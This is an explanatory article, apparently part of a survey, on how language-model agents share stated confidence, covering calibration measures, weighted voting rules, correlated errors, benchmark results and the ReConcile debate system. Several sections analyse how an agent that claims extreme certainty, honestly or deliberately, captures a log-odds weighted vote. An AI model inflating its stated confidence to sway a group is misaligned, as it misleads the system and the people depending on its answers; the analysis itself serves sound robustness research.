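# Sharing confidence between language-model agents, and how overconfident agents exploit it

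## Confidence, calibration and weighted votes among agents

A multi-agent language-model system is a group of language models that work on the same question and produce one answer. Each model is an agent, and the others are its peers. In multi-agent debate, a common design, the agents answer separately, read one another's answers and revise over several rounds. Some systems also attach a confidence to each answer, such as "90 out of 100", and give more weight to agents that report higher confidence. This helps if more confident answers are more likely to be correct. Otherwise, an agent that is overconfident or deliberately claims certainty can decide the group's answer.

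Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, reports that researchers mostly credit the gains from exchanging answers to the agents' different perspectives and the feedback they give each other. An agent that made a calculation error may correct it after reading another agent's working. The agents must still settle on a final answer, and Tillmann finds that they usually do so by taking a majority vote, letting a judge (often another model) choose, or discussing until they all agree.

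A majority vote gives every agent equal weight. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) proves that this is the best policy when all agents are equally accurate and err independently. When some agents know more than others, equal weighting discards information. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on legal questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not identify which one. The models that failed made matters worse by choosing the same wrong option 87% of the time. Confidence is the obvious candidate for identifying the better-informed agents.

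### Measuring confidence

Verbalized confidence is a number or phrase that the model writes in its answer. A language model also assigns a probability to each possible next word, and a program can combine the probabilities of the words in the answer to get probability-based confidence. Agents in these groups normally communicate only through text, so verbalized confidence is easier to share. A third approach is to ask one model the same question many times and measure how often its answers agree.

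Confidence of any kind is calibrated if it matches accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard definition. Of 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, 80 should be right, and the same should hold at every other level:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1]$$

An agent is overconfident when its stated confidence exceeds the rate at which it is right. The usual summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, sort $n$ answers into $M$ bins of similar confidence, take the gap between average accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

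$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose an agent answers 50 questions with 0.9 confidence and gets 35 right (70%), then answers 50 more with 0.6 confidence and gets 30 right (60%). The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.2 and 0, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is their average, 0.1.

An agent can have a low ECE and still give its peers no hint about which of its answers to trust. Suppose two agents each answer 100 open questions and get 60 right. The first always reports 60% confidence. The second reports 90% on fifty questions, of which it gets 45 right, and 30% on the other fifty, of which it gets 15 right. Both are perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but the first lacks discrimination, the ability of confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones. The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC,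 the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The first agent's AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance, and the second's is 0.81. In a vote weighted by confidence, the first agent's answers all carry the same weight, whether they are right or wrong.

The Brier score, which goes back to a paper on weather forecasting, Brier (1950), *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, picks up both properties at once. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability $c_i$ and the outcome $z_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

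$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (c_i - z_i)^2$$

Lower is better. The constant agent scores 0.24 and the discriminating one 0.15.

This problem also occurs in practice. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compares kinds of confidence in five small Qwen2.5 models on 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right. Verbalized confidence, after calibration, had an ECE of 0.037, against 0.070 for agreement among ten sampled answers (lower is better). But agreement did about twice as well on resolution, the part of the Brier score that rewards separating right answers from wrong ones, and had the better Brier score overall (0.147 against 0.171). Verbalized confidence had a low ECE because it stayed close to the average accuracy.

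The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief. If an agent believes its answer is right with probability $p$ but states $c$, its expected penalty is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = p(1-p) + (c-p)^2$$

and the last term vanishes only when $c = p$. An agent that is 60% sure expects a penalty of 0.24 if it says so, and 0.36 if it says 95%. ECE has no such property: a simulation in *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) includes a predictor that always gives the same number, gets a perfect ECE and has a Brier score of 0.25. A vote weighted by confidence isn't a proper scoring rule either. In such a vote a higher number buys more influence, and being wrong costs the agent nothing.

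Recalibration adjusts a model's confidence using past answers whose correctness is known. Guo and colleagues review several methods. Histogram binning, the simplest, groups past answers by confidence. If 70% of those with a confidence between 0.9 and 1 were right, it replaces any new confidence in that range with 0.7. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by a single constant before turning them into probabilities. On a two-way question this leaves the order of the confidences unchanged, so it can correct overconfidence but can't improve discrimination. All these methods rely on new questions resembling the old ones.

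### Two rules for weighting a vote

Take a question with two possible answers, Yes and No. The simplest confidence-weighted vote adds up the confidences behind each answer and picks the larger total. Call this the sum rule. (Some systems adjust the numbers first: ReConcile, a debate system with a section of its own below, rescales stated confidences before adding them.) The log-odds rule instead gives an agent with confidence $c$ the weight

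$$w = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

and adds up those. The two rules treat moderate confidences in a broadly similar way and extreme ones very differently.

| Stated confidence | Weight under the sum rule | Log-odds weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.41 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.39 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 4.60 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 6.91 |

A theorem from economics supports weighting votes by log-odds. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, showed that when voters choose between two answers and are right with known probabilities $p_i$, no decision rule is right more often than a weighted majority with weights $\ln(p_i/(1-p_i))$. The theorem also assumes that the votes are independent and that both answers are equally likely beforehand, as Berend and Kontorovich (2013) explain in *Consistency of weighted majority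 votes*.

This follows from Bayes' rule. The odds start even. A Yes from an agent that is right with probability $p$ multiplies the odds of Yes by $p/(1-p)$, and a No divides them by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the answer with the larger sum of log-odds weights is more probable. Ai and colleagues extend the result to questions with $K$ options, where the weight becomes $\ln\bigl((K-1)p/(1-p)\bigr)$.

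Now suppose two agents say Yes with confidence 0.6 and one says No with 0.95. The sum rule picks Yes by 1.2 to 0.95, while the log-odds rule picks No by 2.94 to 0.81. If all three agents are calibrated and independent, the log-odds rule is right, because the odds of No are 19 to 2.25, or about 89%. The sum rule goes wrong because it gives an agent at 0.6 nearly two thirds of the weight of an agent at 0.95, although 0.6 is only a little better than guessing on a two-way question.

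In the theorem, $p$ is a voter's actual accuracy, but a group of agents usually has only stated confidence. Stated confidence is a valid substitute for $p$ to the extent that the agents are calibrated. Suppose the third agent is right only 60% of the time when it says 0.95. Its vote deserves a weight of 0.41, the same as each of the others, and No is 40% likely. The log-odds rule still picks No because it uses the stated 0.95. The sum rule now gets the better answer, more or less by accident, because it discounts most of the third agent's claimed confidence.

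Berend and Kontorovich study an intermediate rule, with weights of $p - \tfrac12$, for cases where accuracy is known only roughly. In the example, it gives 0.45 for No and 0.2 for Yes, so it picks No, as the log-odds rule does. But no agent can weigh more than 0.5, so, as Berend and Kontorovich point out, the rule can't take advantage of a single very competent expert as the log-odds rule can.

### How one claim captures the group

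Capture occurs when a group adopts one agent's answer because of its weight, not because it is right. This is hard to do under the sum rule, because no agent's vote can weigh more than 1, and two peers at 0.51 are enough to outvote a claim of complete certainty. Log-odds weights have no upper limit. A claim of 0.999 weighs 6.91, which beats four agents at 0.8 (5.55 together) and just loses to five (6.93), but a claim of 0.9991 weighs 7.01 and beats all five. Each additional nine after the decimal point adds about 2.3, enough to cancel between one and two more agents at 0.8, and a claim of exactly 1 has infinite weight.

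Ai and colleagues give the general condition. On a two-way question, agent $i$ outweighs all its peers together, even if they are unanimous, once its own value exceeds

$$\frac{\prod_{j \neq i} p_j}{\prod_{j \neq i} p_j + \prod_{j \neq i}(1-p_j)}$$

This expression is the probability that the peers would be right if they all agreed. For four peers at 0.8, it is 0.996. Ai and colleagues present the condition as a curiosity, the rare case in which a group can't improve on an exceptionally strong member. That's a fair reading if the formula uses true accuracies, and the group should then follow that member. If it uses stated confidences, the formula gives the confidence an agent has to exceed to outvote its peers. This threshold rises somewhat with more answer options. With four options, an agent stating 0.999 outweighs three agreeing peers at 0.8 but not four.

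A majority vote among five independent agents, each right 80% of the time on two-way questions, is right 94% of the time. If one agent claims 0.999 confidence on every question while the other four honestly say 0.8, the log-odds rule always gives that agent's answer, and the group's accuracy falls to 80%. Under the sum rule, the majority still wins every time and accuracy stays at 94%. If the claim of 0.999 is true, the log-odds rule is right 99.9% of the time and the sum rule about 97%. So in this group, compared with the sum rule, the log-odds rule gains less than 3 percentage points if the agent's claim is true and loses 14 if it is false. It is more accurate overall only if at least 84% of the agents that make such claims are real experts.

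The break-even point depends on the numbers, but the asymmetry comes from the shape of the logarithm. The rule that works best for calibrated reports is also the most vulnerable to false ones, because it accepts extreme claims as stated and gives them nearly all the weight. One alternative is to weight agents by the accuracy of their checked past answers instead of by the confidence they state. Stan and Napoletano (2026), in *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*, do this for councils of language models with the Nitzan–Paroush rule, which can give a negative weight to an agent that is usually wrong.

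### When agents make the same mistakes

Everything so far has assumed that agents err independently. For language models this assumption is false, often badly so. The size of the problem for two agents follows from a formula that Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use for the rate at which two models accept the same false claim. If their error rates are $e_1$ and $e_2$ and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the rate is

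$$e_1 e_2 + \rho\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)}\sqrt{e_2(1-e_2)}$$

If two models have error rates of 10% and 5% and their errors are independent, both are wrong 0.5% of the time. If their errors overlap as much as possible, both are wrong 5% of the time, even though each model's accuracy is unchanged.

Mixing models from different developers reduces the correlation between their errors, but the benefit for the final answer may be small. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more correlated among models from the same developer or with the same architecture, and also among more accurate models. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models, reading the models' verdicts from their internal activations. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared false acceptance fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second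 way of reading the activations, that rate rose slightly.

For larger groups, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts the average correlation $\bar\phi$ between the errors of $k$ agents into a number of effective votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

Kohli had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and scored them against the majority judgment of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between models was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% for independent voters with the same error rates. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. In Stan and Napoletano's three-model councils, unanimous answers were wrong 18% of the time.

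Better weights do little about this. Kohli tested methods that weight votes by accuracy, and they closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, even with the correct answers available for setting the weights. Chen (2026) notes in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that a vote that returns one of its members' answers can't be right when every member is wrong, however it is weighted. On a standard mathematics test, 67 models all failed the same 5.2% of problems, although this estimate rests on just 17 problems.

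Debate adds another source of dependence between votes, because the agents read each other's messages before they vote. Nitzan and Paroush proved in *The significance of independent decisions in uncertain dichotomous choice situations* (1984) that, with optimal weights and the voters' skills held fixed, no pattern of mutual influence beats independent voting. Members who just follow a leader add no information and should get no weight. The proof doesn't cover groups whose members become more accurate by learning from the exchange, which is what the designers of debate hope for. Whether agents in a given debate learn or just follow is an empirical question.

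Correcting for shared errors is statistically right, but it also makes the group easier to capture. In the earlier example, five agents at 0.8 had a combined weight of 6.93, just enough to outweigh a claim of 0.999. If the five are copies of one model that always make the same mistakes, their agreement should have a weight of only 1.39. After that correction, a lone dissenter whose errors are unrelated to theirs can outweigh them by claiming only a little more than 0.8.

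## How well models' stated confidence matches their accuracy

In 2026, several research groups measured how well calibrated models are when they answer alone. Calibration error depends heavily on the model and on how hard the question is.

### ConfidenceBench

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes ConfidenceBench, a test that put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A quarter of the questions are spatial puzzles, such as where a marble ends up after someone drops it into a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over. A quarter are multi-step calculations, and a quarter ask for a particular word from a well-known book. The rest are "unknowable", such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The questions are private, so they can't have been in the models' training data.

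Each model was prompted to pick one of four options and give a probability from 0 to 100 that its choice was correct, with 25 meaning a random guess. Each model went through the questions three times. A refusal or an unreadable reply counted as a random answer at 25% confidence.

The score is the Brier score, and the baseline is an honest guesser that picks at random and always says 25%. Its expected score is

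$$0.25 \times 0.75^2 + 0.75 \times 0.25^2 = 0.1875$$

Five of the 15 models did worse than this baseline. Even a perfectly calibrated model can do worse than the guesser. For example, a model that is right 67% of the time and always states 67% confidence scores 0.22. A fairer baseline is $a(1-a)$, the score a model with average accuracy $a$ would get by always stating $a$ as its confidence. The last column of the table gives this figure for the five models that did worse than the guesser, four that did better and a human volunteer.

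| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score if it always stated its average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
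| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

By this comparison, stated confidence was useful for Claude Opus 4.1 and barely useful for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It was useless for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and much worse than having no stated confidence for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Flash-Lite gave nearly all its answers a confidence either near 25% or between 80% and 100%, and its high confidence had little to do with whether an answer was right.

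ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated, which was Claude Opus 4.6. The two are level on the Brier score to three decimals, so the claim looks thin at first. But the Brier score also rewards accuracy, and Gemini was right more often. Claude's stated confidence improved its score by 0.079 over a constant number, and Gemini's by only 0.040. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 make the point more plainly: they are almost equally accurate, and one has twice the calibration error of the other. A group therefore can't infer from an agent's accuracy that its confidence is reliable.

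Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation, and GPT-5 did better with standard or high reasoning than with low. Newer models were not always better, since Flash-Lite is from a later generation than the Gemini 2.5 models that beat it. Only two models had a lower (better) Brier score than the human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, but one person is a small sample.

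More recent models can still be overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering agents, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. In the same audit, Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on clean questions and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. On a two-way question, the log-odds rule would give an agent that states 98% confidence about 2.6 times the weight of an equally accurate peer that states 82%.

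The gap between stated confidence and accuracy can be far larger on problems at the limit of a model's ability. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra 100 open conjectures in geometry and dropped 13 after an audit. On the other 87, the model estimated its chance of success at 62% on average and resolved 10%.

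### Too sure on hard questions, not sure enough on easy ones

Models tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. Overall, the models' stated confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law-school entrance exam, where they got 59% right. Nearly all of them were underconfident on the easier science trivia and reading comprehension questions.

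These question sets differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built another, LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. The prompt gives a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official US life tables supply the real probability. Guessing to within one year is hard and guessing to within 20 is easy, and the model is given the range before it answers.

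For the one-year window, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2% and their accuracy was 9.6%. For the 20-year window, their stated confidence was 80.5% and their accuracy was 92.0%. Psychologists found the same pattern in people decades ago and call it the hard-easy effect. If confidence responds to difficulty, but less than accuracy does, it will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones, so no special bias is needed to explain the effect.

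Models varied widely in how much their stated confidence fell as difficulty increased. Michael and colleagues regressed overconfidence on difficulty, which gives a slope of about 0 if a model's confidence falls as fast as its accuracy and about 1 if its confidence doesn't change with difficulty. The slope averaged 0.17 for the five models marketed as reasoning models and 0.73 for the six chat models. Claude Haiku 3, an old and small model, had a slope of 0.996 and stated about 80% confidence on average, however wide the window. The reasoning models also had a much lower calibration error than the chat models (0.037 against 0.150).

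When a group weights votes by confidence, the correction an agent's confidence needs depends on how hard the question is. Suppose an agent always reports 0.9 confidence on two-way questions and is right on 95% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones. The correct log-odds weight for its vote is 2.94 on an easy question and 0.41 on a hard one. If half of its past questions were hard, recalibration replaces 0.9 with the agent's average accuracy, 0.775, which gives its vote a weight of 1.24 on every question. That is less than half the correct weight on easy questions and three times the correct weight on hard ones. The excess weight on hard questions probably does more harm, because agents disagree more often on those questions and weights matter only when agents disagree.

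Overconfidence does less damage when all agents share it, because multiplying every weight in a vote by the same factor leaves the winner unchanged. Differences between agents on the same question distort the vote, such as when one agent lowers its confidence because the question is hard and another doesn't. A group also can't assume that higher confidence means higher accuracy, since the relation between the two was reversed on the programming test BigCodeBench, as the section on MARGIN explains.

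### Numbers that hardly vary

An agent's confidence can also be useless to its peers because it barely varies. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), five copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, each answered 4,900 questions from the academic test MMLU-Pro before any discussion. The agents got 75% of their 24,500 answers right. Their stated confidence averaged 99.45 out of 100 on right answers and 97.20 on wrong ones.

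Under the sum rule, such weights have almost no effect. Three wrong agents at 0.972 total 2.92 and two right agents at 0.9945 total 1.99, so the group follows the majority, as it would without stated confidences. The log-odds rule magnifies the difference, to weights of 3.55 and 5.20, but at these averages the three wrong agents still win, by 10.64 to 10.39. The log-odds rule also becomes erratic, because a confidence of 100 gets infinite weight, and an average of 99.45 on a scale that ends at 100 implies that a large share of the answers were at 99 or 100. A group would have to cap or recalibrate these numbers before using them.

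The 2.25-point gap still carries some information about accuracy. Probability-based confidence had a wider gap, 91.69 on right answers against 87.14 on wrong ones, but it also varied far more from answer to answer. Measured in standard deviations, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about twice as well (roughly 0.6 against 0.3), even though the stated numbers were concentrated near the top of the scale.

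Small models' stated confidence may barely distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) asked Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, 1,000 trivia questions. It answered 57% correctly but gave a confidence at the top of the scale 97.7% of the time. The AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, was 0.554, barely better than chance (0.5). Recalibration would replace nearly every confidence score with something close to 57%, so a vote weighted by confidence would in effect be an ordinary majority vote.

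### Why stated confidence runs high

Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor (a base model) into a chat assistant, is often blamed for overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after this tuning on MMLU, an easier version of MMLU-Pro. The average ECE of probability-based confidence rose from 0.06 to 0.19 after tuning, and to 0.22 when the prompt also used the normal chat format, with marked turns for user and assistant. Accuracy improved by about 5 points across both changes. One proposed mechanism, which the paper takes from earlier work, is that the reward models used in this training give higher scores to confident answers whether or not they are correct.

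Models are poorly calibrated even before tuning, and tuning makes them worse. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models to rate each answer option as a percentage, the base models had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.39, and the tuned models in chat format had 0.61. These figures are high partly because three of every four options were wrong. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for training models to be self-consistent, notes that reinforcement learning can degrade calibration further, but it doesn't always. Reasoning models go through a great deal of reinforcement learning, and they were the best calibrated models on LifeEval.

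Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that models rate an answer higher when it appears as their own. They showed each model a question with one of the four options as the answer, placed either in the assistant's turn or in the user's message, and asked how likely it was to be correct. Confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher on average when the answer was in the assistant's turn, depending on how the researchers asked. The effect also appeared on mathematics problems and open-ended questions, and in GPT-5.2, where it ranged from 8 to 22 points. The researchers call this ownership bias, which is a slightly loose term, since the answer's position in the conversation was enough to raise confidence. In the main experiment, they had put every option into the assistant's turn, including ones the model would never have chosen.

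The confidences in the four options for one question should add up to 100%. They totaled 198% to 315% when the answer was in the assistant's turn, and 135% to 243% when it was in the user's message. Moving the answer to the user's message therefore reduces overconfidence but doesn't eliminate it. The fix is still easy to apply, because it needs no retraining and no access to the model's internals.

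In a debate, an agent's earlier answers normally appear in its own turns, while its peers' answers appear in the user's message, so this bias should favour whatever the agent said first. The bias may also mean that peers are less overconfident about an answer than the agent that gave it. Both points are conjecture, because the experiments didn't include groups of agents.

### Evidence from inside the models

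In the small models whose internals researchers have examined, the internal state contains information about whether an answer is right, but this information mostly doesn't reach the stated confidence. Without it, better questions about confidence would achieve little. Cacioli trained a simple classifier on Gemma's internal activations for the same trivia questions on which its stated confidence was close to chance, and the classifier separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.8.

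Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied how three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters internally represent their accuracy and their stated confidence. A model's internal state at a given layer is a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. Miao and Ungar looked for the direction in that space that best predicts how often the model gets a question right over 50 attempts, and the direction that best predicts the confidence it states. Both predictions worked well. But the cosine similarity between the two directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles, stayed below 0.04 in every layer of the model they report in detail, which is about as low as for two random directions in so large a space.

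The relation was worse when the model had to rate its confidence and solve the problem in response to the same prompt. Miao and Ungar, who used a different method to find the directions, measured a similarity of up to +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, and as low as −0.63 when it did both. However, the model had to give its confidence before its working, so this doesn't directly cover agents that answer first and rate their confidence afterwards, as most agents in debates do.

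They then tested whether the confidence direction causally affects stated confidence. By adding it to or subtracting it from Mistral 7B's internal state, they could move the model's average stated confidence on mathematics problems to anywhere between 23% and 99%. When they adjusted the state separately for each question, so that stated confidence matched the internal estimate of accuracy, Mistral's ECE fell from 0.35 to 0.03.

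Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of the network that raise a model's stated confidence. They had two models with 3 billion parameters answer factual questions and then rate their confidence in their answers. When an answer was wrong, they replaced it with the correct one and ran the rating again. In some cases confidence dropped sharply, meaning the model had been more confident in its wrong answer than in the correct one. They traced those cases to a small set of components in the middle and late layers, largely the same ones across three sets of questions. Cutting less than 0.6% of the network's connections removed about three quarters of the models' preference for high confidence ratings over low ones.

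Shifting the activity of just ten components reduced expected calibration error (ECE) on one set of trivia questions from 0.49 to 0.11 in one model and from 0.57 to 0.02 in the other. The gains on MMLU were smaller. Some of the improvement may come from making the stated confidences more uniform, since in the second model the intervention with the lowest ECE (0.018) had a worse Brier score than a milder one with an ECE of 0.063.

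These studies are good evidence that small models are overconfident at least partly because they fail to report information already in their internal state. Whether this holds for the much larger models at the top of ConfidenceBench is unknown, though their better scores suggest that their stated confidence matches their internal state more closely. The interventions also need access to a model's internals, which a group of agents built on commercial models doesn't have.

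Training can also connect a model's stated confidence to its accuracy, but this method is fragile. Cacioli fine-tuned Gemma to state a confidence based on how many of ten sampled answers were correct. The planned version failed because its training data left out questions the model usually got wrong, and so contained almost no examples of low confidence. With those questions included, AUROC rose from 0.554 to 0.774, but the model then stated almost only 5% or 95% confidence, and its accuracy on trivia fell by 7.5 points.

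### Where stated confidence still helps

Even poorly calibrated confidence can improve a vote if it distinguishes right answers from wrong ones well enough. The stated confidence of the better models on ConfidenceBench clearly does, and on LifeEval the stated confidence of the reasoning models had an average correlation of 0.94 with the real probability of being right, compared with 0.48 for the other models. Stated confidence also carries some information that probability-based confidence does not. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that stated confidence was the weaker guide to accuracy, but that each measure helps to predict when a model will decline to answer, even after controlling for the other.

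Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence for confidence-weighted voting in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*. They drew 16 answers to each question from GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, on eight classification tasks. A plain majority vote was right 73.1% of the time. Accuracy rose to 75.3% when the model also labelled each answer "very confident", "moderately confident" or "uncertain", and these labels counted for 3, 2 and 1 votes. It reached 78.3% when each vote was weighted by a confidence score from 0 to 10, which is the sum rule on a different scale. The finer scale probably helped because it allowed finer distinctions between answers.

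The 5-point gain is substantial, but part of it could come from a change of prompt, because the plain vote used answers from a prompt that didn't ask for confidence. An unweighted vote over the answers that had confidence scores would have isolated the effect of the weighting. Zhang and colleagues call the study an illustration and advise testing stated confidence on the task at hand before relying on it.

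Their main results, from 30 open models, are much less encouraging. The correlation between stated and probability-based confidence on individual questions averaged only 0.135. Adding criticism, approval or even irrelevant remarks to the prompt raised stated confidence and made it track probability-based confidence less closely. Messages between agents often contain criticism and approval, and confidence does rise during discussion, as a later section on debates between honest agents describes.

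The voting study also tests about the easiest case for a confidence-weighted vote. All 16 votes came from the same model answering the same question, so any overconfidence raised all the weights together and largely cancelled out. It doesn't cancel out in a group of different models. If Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Opus 4.6 voted together on a hard question, the model that gives 90% confidence regardless of difficulty would tend to outweigh the one that appropriately lowers its confidence.

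## ReConcile: discussion and a vote weighted by stated confidence

*RECONCILE* (Chen, Saha and Bansal, 2023) introduced an early system in which agents share their confidence, and researchers still build on it and use it as a baseline. Its three agents were ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude 2. Newer models have long superseded all three, and Anthropic retired Claude 2 in July 2025 (*Model deprecations*). The accuracy figures below are therefore mainly useful for comparing the parts of the system with one another.

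### From separate answers to a weighted vote

In the first phase, each agent reasons through the question step by step on its own, then gives an answer, an explanation and a confidence between 0 and 1.

The second phase is a discussion of up to three rounds. In each round, every agent receives a prompt that groups the previous round's responses by answer and lists how many agents gave each answer, along with their explanations and stated confidences. The agent then says which points it agrees or disagrees with and gives a new answer, explanation and confidence.

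The prompts also contain sample explanations, which Chen and colleagues call convincing samples. To find them, the researchers looked for questions that an agent got wrong by itself but right after reading a human's explanation. For example, ChatGPT first denied that the tongue is part of a creature's head, but changed its answer after reading that the tongue is inside the mouth and the mouth is part of the head. The researchers collected four such examples for each agent and showed them to the other agents, which were supposed to learn what kind of explanation changes that agent's answer.

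The discussion stops when all agents agree or the rounds run out. In the third phase, the group's answer in round $r$ is the one with the largest total weight:

$$\hat a^{(r)} = \arg\max_a \sum_i f\bigl(p_i^{(r)}\bigr)\,\mathbb{1}\bigl(a_i^{(r)} = a\bigr)$$

Here $p_i^{(r)}$ is the confidence that agent $i$ states, and the last factor is 1 if the agent gave answer $a$ and 0 otherwise. If $f$ left the confidences unchanged, this would be the sum rule. But Chen and colleagues found that models state high confidence nearly all the time, which makes the raw numbers hard to tell apart, so they chose an $f$ that spreads them out:

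| Stated confidence | Weight in ReConcile | Log-odds weight × 0.27 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | infinite |
| 0.9 to below 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.80 (at 0.95) |
| 0.8 to below 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.47 (at 0.85) |
| above 0.6 to below 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.30 (at 0.75) |
| 0.6 or less | 0.1 | 0.11 (at 0.6) |

The last column shows the log-odds weights for a two-way question, scaled so that the two rules agree at 0.95. The match is surprisingly close, given that Chen and colleagues chose their weights by trying five sets of numbers. In effect, ReConcile uses a rough log-odds rule with a cap, so a claim of complete certainty gets about the weight that the log-odds rule would give to 0.975.

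Chen and colleagues call this step recalibration and report that it lowers the expected calibration error. But the table doesn't depend on how often any agent is right. They didn't fit a correction to data because that would require many questions with known answers, and they wanted ReConcile to work with only a few examples. The table also leaves a confidence of 1.0 unchanged, although an agent that claims certainty can't be underconfident and may well be overconfident.

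### How much confidence contributed

The most detailed tests use StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require several facts to answer, such as whether ten gallons of seawater could crush a six-year-old. On a sample of 100 questions, ReConcile was right 79.0% of the time. The best of its three agents alone, Claude 2, scored 73.7%, and the best debate among copies of a single model scored 71.3%. On the full test set, ReConcile scored 78.4% and debate scored 71.4%.

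To find out which parts mattered, Chen and colleagues removed them one at a time:

| Version | Accuracy on StrategyQA |
|---|---|
| Full ReConcile | 79.0% |
| No confidence | 77.7% |
| Answers not grouped | 76.7% |
| No sample explanations | 74.5% |
| ChatGPT in all three seats | 72.2% |

Removing confidence made the smallest difference, 1.3 percentage points. The version without it left confidence out of the discussion and replaced the weighted vote with a majority vote, so this figure combines the effects of both uses. The difference is no larger than the standard deviation across repeated runs, which was 1.6 points for the full system and 1.3 for the version without confidence.

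Using three different models instead of three copies of ChatGPT made the largest difference, 6.8 points. Chen and colleagues credit the diversity of the agents, and the different models' explanations did vary more than those of the ChatGPT copies. But ChatGPT was also the weakest of the three models on these questions, so the all-ChatGPT version also replaced two agents with less accurate ones.

A separate experiment compared ways of choosing the final answer. The weighted vote answered 79.0% of questions correctly, a majority vote 77.1%, and taking the most confident agent's answer 74.7%. Letting the most confident agent decide was therefore worse than ignoring confidence, and only a point better than Claude 2 working alone.

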